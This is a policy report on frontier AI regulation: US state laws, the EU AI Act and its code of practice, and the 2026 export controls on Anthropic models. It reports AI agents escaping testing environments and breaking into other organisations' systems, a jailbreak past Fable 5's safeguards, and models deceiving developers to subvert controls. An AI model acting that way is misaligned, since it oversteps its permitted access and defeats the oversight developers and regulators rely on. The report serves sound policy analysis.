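In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, although general whistleblower laws still protect others. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California makes the protection easier to enforce. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

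Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check a developer's claims. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require that the review take place at its offices and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

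The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody, in Illinois or elsewhere, has the infrastructure to do such audits credibly. Lawmakers left almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits, which gives auditors some time to prepare. Auditors also only have to check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company can pass with a framework that would not make its models safe.

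### If an employee copied the weights

In 2029, with all three laws fully in force, a large developer would not have to tell any of the three states that an engineer had copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model if nobody had been hurt. This would be true even if the company did not know where the copy was.

The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same for incident reports in all three states. It covers four kinds of event:

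- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

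A theft that has not yet hurt anyone fits none of these. Each law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

Suppose that six months after the theft, someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The company must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. It must tell the New York office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the incident has happened. But the company may not realise that its model was involved, and any report would come at least six months after the weights were stolen.

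The states could still act on the original theft if the company had broken its own framework. Each law requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes staff. If the company had promised that no employee acting alone could export the weights, and this engineer did so, an attorney general could sue. The fine for a first violation could not exceed $1 million, far less than a leading model costs to develop. A company that had promised only weak protection, and provided it, would owe no fine. No state sets a minimum level of security, and none can order the company to improve its defences or withhold the model.

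An attorney general would also have to find out about the broken promise. In California or Illinois, a member of the security team could report it with legal protection. The Illinois auditor might discover it too, perhaps many months later. New York has neither safeguard, but its new office can write rules, including more reporting requirements. It might be able to require companies to report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, which would be a simple way to close the gap.

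The whistleblower part of California's SB 53 uses a broader definition that also covers weight thefts that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not require companies to report anything.

### What California's law has produced so far

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so it is the only one with a record to judge. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services' first annual account of them is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That account will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Published frameworks are easier to find but are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already been publishing them voluntarily.

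A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), calls SB 53 a "critical first step" whose main value is to generate evidence for later policy. One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, so the group knew the subject well and had some ties to it. The report recommends that California expand its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

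The second of these needs is already pressing. The report notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Under SB 53's definition, a company would probably not have to report such a break-in if it hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

Some people who usually distrust regulation support the basic approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The same institute had published the attack on federal vetting of models, but the two positions are compatible because a disclosure law does not require officials to certify that a model is safe. The R Street Institute, another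 free-market think tank, was more critical and put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list.

### The patchwork objection

Many opponents of state AI laws object more to the prospect of 50 different laws than to what any one of them requires. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argues that the United States has learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), his response to a federal framework from Senator Cantwell, he concludes that a national law would help only if it replaced the state laws. Trump has made a similar argument on behalf of start-ups.

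The start-up argument is weak against these three laws, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of their requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), finds the same core template in all three, and Dunne, in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), thinks the states coordinated them intentionally. A company could meet most of the requirements by writing one detailed framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours. It would still have to file separate statements in New York and Illinois, pay a share of each state's administrative costs and hire an auditor for Illinois. New York can also write new rules, which could make the laws differ more.

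The governors reply that they acted because the federal government had not. Hochul said New York's law created "a unified benchmark" with California's while the federal government lagged behind. Pritzker said at his signing ceremony that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Under the laws, each state can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute also required independent audits.

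In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, deny that inaction in Congress gives states this authority. They cite the constitutional doctrine that bars states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce, and argue that the bills then pending in California and New York risked imposing costs far beyond those states' borders that outweighed the local benefits. They wrote before Newsom signed SB 53 and before New York trimmed its bill. A challenger would now have to show that publishing a framework and filing reports is an excessive burden, which seems difficult because the largest companies already did much of this voluntarily.

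### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that it would have prevented states, cities and counties from enforcing such laws. The proposal failed that July, and a second attempt also failed.

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order directs federal agencies to challenge them and threatens to withhold federal funds. According to Dunne, it led several states, including Colorado, Utah and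 Texas, to withdraw or narrow AI legislation. It did not stop Illinois or New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

In March 2026 the White House published the policies it wanted Congress to turn into a national standard overriding state rules. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the administration defended the plan partly by attacking "woke" laws in Democratic states, and named the RAISE Act as an example. Yet the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill would write much of the three states' approach into federal law while suspending state laws.

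By mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed a law to override the three states' laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono expected the next Congress to want stricter rules than Trump, who could veto any bill, would accept. He sees this as an opening for a light federal law. If Congress and Trump cannot agree on one, the state laws will stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

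## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to any company, American ones included, that offers an AI model in Europe. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable models to assess the dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the Act's requirements for these models until 2 August 2026, and by early December its known enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic consisted of written questions.

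### Which models the rules cover

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold that it judges equally capable or influential.

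The American state laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A leading model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but none of the three state laws. The Commission's power to designate models also makes it harder to escape the Act through more efficient training.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can give notice before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. No American law has required similar notice since Trump ended Biden's reporting duty.

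Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, imposes four duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with "adequate" cybersecurity. An explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and cyberattacks. The Act does not specify which tests a company must run or how much security is adequate.

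### The code's safety and security chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of that detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission published it in July 2025 after nine months of drafting. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk.

Each signatory writes a safety framework, much as the American state laws require. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one it defines levels of risk and decides in advance which levels it will accept. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. These forecasts could give officials months of warning, if the companies make them honestly.

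A signatory promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is stronger than a promise to disclose information, and it applies to every signatory, which should ease some of the competitive pressure. But, as with the American frameworks, each company sets its own criteria and could loosen them under pressure from a rival.

Outside evaluators provide a partial check. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. A company can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched early and properly for evaluators and found none.

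The company records the results in a model report, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, considers one of the chapter's most notable requirements. The report must describe the model, how the company assessed and reduced its risks, and why the company decided to proceed. It must also describe how the company has already used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release, so this is not a licensing system.

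The table shows what a signatory sends the AI Office without waiting for a request.

| Information | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model will cross the computing threshold | Within two weeks of the company's knowing |
| Safety framework | Within five working days of the company's confirming it, which it must do within four weeks of the notice |
| Model report | By release in Europe, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
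| Updated report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Later incident reports | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

Most of this information stays confidential. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European officials learn much more than the public.

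### Security and stolen weights

Signatories must specify, in a "security goal", the kinds of attacker their defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do or soon will. The code does not require a particular level on RAND's security scale, so a company could leave out the most capable foreign intelligence services if it could justify not expecting them. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

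The incident rules cover weight thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, which are a gap in the American state laws. The code treats the removal of weights from a company's systems as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company must report within five days of learning that its model is involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they might have missed.

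The five-day rule comes from the code, however. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage and violations of fundamental rights but does not mention theft. A company that has not signed the code could argue that it need not report stolen weights until they cause harm.

### Who signed and who refused

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list in August 2025.

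Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The rule on stolen weights gives his objection some basis, although a code that only repeated the Act would have given developers no new information.

Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the code. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply, while other developers must show this another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

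### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Before August 2026 the AI Office could meet developers and receive their documents, but it could not punish an unhelpful company. It still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If these are not enough, it can now demand information, and a company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

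If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. Officials may ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. They may also make the company switch off logging of their activity, which keeps it from learning which tests they run but removes a record that could help trace a leak. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security.

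The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

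Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far above the fines in the American state laws.

### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

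The first hard case arose during the summer, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the Act, which suggests that the reporting duty had some effect even before the Commission could impose fines. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

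Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

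On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model's release. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, since both occurred during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The recital on incident reports helps the Commission because it refers to cases in which "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law. Whether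 the exemption applies may also depend on whether the models were already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends with a model's release.

### What the "digital omnibus" changed

While the AI Office was preparing to use its powers, EU lawmakers relaxed other parts of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, followed complaints that late technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, a separate category based on what a system does, to December 2027. Companies that build such systems into regulated products have until August 2028.

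The omnibus did not change the duties of frontier developers or the Commission's powers over them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, it did not roll back anything already in force. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### How much European officials can see

The AI Office has a legal right to more information about American frontier models than any of the three American states has, but much of what it receives is self-reported by the companies. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission could check these claims by using its power to inspect models, but it had not yet done so with OpenAI or Anthropic.

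The AI Office has even less visibility into internal deployment. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research until June and then releases it in Europe. The AI Office would probably know from the first notice that the model existed, but it would not learn how the company had used the model until it received the model report in June. During those five months, the internal version may have had fewer safeguards. California, by contrast, would normally receive a summary of the risks of internal use every three months.

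If the company never released the model in Europe, the AI Office might learn nothing about it. Another of the Act's recitals excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Some legal scholars think that internal deployment can still bring a model under the Act unless its only purpose is scientific research. Even if they are right, it is unclear how the Act would apply to a model used only inside a company's offices in California.

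The AI Office also needs people who can understand what it receives. The Next Web put the enforcing unit at 36 people in July 2026. Virkkunen said it had over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had attracted strong researchers, including some from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, but had not appointed a head of the safety unit. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In July Fortune (2026) reported that the office was hiring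 another 38 people. That may be enough people to question a few companies closely, but probably not to test every important model.

The American government could limit what Europe learns through secrecy orders and political pressure. The code lets companies redact their model reports where national security laws require it, so an American secrecy order could keep the most sensitive findings from the AI Office. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminate against those companies. This pressure did not stop the Commission from sending its first requests on schedule, but it may make officials more reluctant to fine an American company.

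The Commission hopes that the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 midterm elections will make Washington more willing to agree on global rules. Until then, if the Commission used its strongest sanction and withdrew a leading American model from the European market, European businesses would lose access to it, including those that use it to find flaws in their own software. The AI Office could also end up knowing less about the model's successors if the developer decided not to offer them in Europe.

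## The June 2026 order on early access and the export controls on Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited frontier developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. After private negotiations, both models were available again by 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited one of its own launches at officials' request. Many observers concluded that the United States now had a licensing system that no law had established.

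### What the order offers developers

The government already tested some models under voluntary agreements with CAISI, a civilian office. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024, before the Trump administration gave the office its current name.

The new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead lets an intelligence agency decide which models are covered. It tells several departments to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

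The June 2026 order's threshold depends on what a model can do, unlike the computing thresholds in Biden's order and the state laws. But the threshold is secret, so a company cannot check its model against it. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait considerably longer for the model.

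The order makes access subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, because a leak from a government tester could give the model to a rival or a foreign spy. It does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming.

In May, Trump had scrapped an earlier draft that included a 90-day review, after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China, according to the R Street Institute. Section 3(c) of the final order addressed the same worry by providing that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

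### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It is in the same class as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations, but has additional safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly unlocks what a model's safeguards block.

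A researcher at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a way past the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

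The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and repair its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

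The government published no technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account that CAISI had little influence on the decision. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 does not settle the matter either, because a demonstration shows only what the testers tried, and the same technique might have produced worse results on a harder target.

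### The partial release and the restoration

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. He had decided that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

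Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, after 19 days. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) notes that the model had new guardrails that send more requests to weaker models. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the changes had made it safer.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to release the model openly but instead limited access to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The company described the limit as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

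The Center for American Progress recounts that on 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light, and that GPT-5.6 became generally available the next day. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Google announced on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

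OpenAI waited even though no public order forced it to. It had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models off the market, and officials later made the threat explicit. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

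### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline and went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework.

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. That sounds looser than the order, which envisaged a measurable threshold for cyber capabilities. The framework excludes open models. Officials from several agencies review the models and encouraged companies to submit those that are nearly ready for release.

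### The legal basis of the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under this law. Many of the controls rely on published lists, so a company can look up whether its product needs a licence for a given country.

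Lutnick used a faster method, an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The bureau does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. According to Kessler, it also does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

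The letter cited section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide ban under this provision. A Russian agent might use an American's account as easily as a Canadian's, and the letter did not stop Americans from using the models and passing on the answers. Both points weaken an argument the government could make for a worldwide ban, that an agent might otherwise use the account of someone in a third country.

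Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent him twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department completed the interagency process and public notice that the Act requires before identifying such a technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. It also asks whether the department tested other companies' models against the same standard.

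### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even a valid licence requirement applies only if the company exports something. Under the regulations, a company can export by sending a controlled item out of the country or by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats the second kind, called a "deemed export", as an export to the foreigner's home country. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners for this purpose.

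If a French engineer on a work visa handles the weights of Mythos 5 at Anthropic's San Francisco office, she has access to the technology itself, so this is probably a release and therefore a deemed export to France. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the clearest fit for export law.

A German student in Boston who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay gets text back but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either.

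A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract is outside the United States, so the rule on deemed exports does not apply. The question is whether Anthropic has sent the model to Canada. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would have little purpose if the bureau already had that power.

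The letter's legal basis was thus strongest when applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading developers as high as 70% and conclude that such a ban locks out most of them. That overstates the effect, because the figure includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents.

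### How the government might defend it

The government could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers (described in a later section). Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the regulations exempt a similar case, object code, from the rule on deemed exports. Object code is the version of a program that a computer runs, and a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer a release if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code one.

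A better argument may be that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could include working instructions for a cyberattack. Anthropic would clearly be releasing those instructions to anyone who received them. Rozenshtein raised this possibility, but it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the entire model, even for tasks such as correcting essays. To defend a total ban, the government would have to prove that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

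Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for software that a company has already distributed widely. This argument would be awkward to combine with the claim that users never receive the model, because wide distribution means that many users have received the software.

The government had other possible routes, but each has its own weaknesses.

| Legal route | What it would offer | Main difficulty |
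|---|---|---|
| Putting model weights on the export control list | A published rule for all developers | The Trump administration abandoned Biden's rule on weights in May 2025, and ordinary users never receive weights |
| A temporary listing for newly controlled items | A public rule with technical thresholds | Officials would have to identify the capabilities that worry them, and would still have to show that access is an export |
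| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia under this law | Congress exempted "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| The 2019 emergency order on communications technology | An emergency that a president has already declared | It concerns foreign technology entering the United States |
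| The Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power over remote access | It was still a bill when Lutnick wrote his letter |

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that Fable's answers are informational materials. Anthropic negotiated with the department, and Fable 5 returned a week after Legion sued, restoring most of what the company had lost. A court may therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether answering a prompt is an export, and the department could then use the same argument again.

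### The debate over "de facto licensing"

The term fits some companies better than others. OpenAI acted much like a licence applicant: it showed its model to officials, restricted the launch when they asked and released the model widely once they approved. But the framework reportedly excludes open models, and it will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. It is unknown what would happen to a leading developer that declined to take part, although Kessler's remark gives such a developer a reason to participate.

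Some people think governments need such a power. Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks in light of an independent assessment. The main argument for acting by letter is speed. If a jailbreak does turn a public model into a cyber weapon, attackers can use it within hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on AI models, accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed.

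Others accept the power but object to its use without standards. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody knows the requirements for approval, seemingly not even the administration. Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argues that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to ban a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new frontier models. A workable standard would have to define how much a jailbreak must unlock, and how easily, before the government steps in.

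The lack of a standard also makes it harder to rule out that officials acted on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon was already trying to exclude the company from military work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated Lutnick's letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Its later request to OpenAI suggests that officials were concerned with more than punishing Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

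A third group opposes government approval of AI models in principle. Londoño, of the Cato Institute, expects any such system to bring regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. But he thinks the informal version may be worse than an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which must at least decide on technical grounds and follow a process companies know in advance. Adam Thierer of R Street called the new arrangement more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

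R Street also doubts that export controls can work on a cloud service, which has no shipments to track and whose users can disguise where they are. This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but a weaker one against a power to suspend a model altogether, since a company can do that in an evening, as Anthropic did.

Many of these critics want Congress to act. Rozenshtein wants it to set meaningful standards and a defined process, and Londoño asks for a law limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. They disagree mainly about whether the law should let the government block a release.

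### What the government learned

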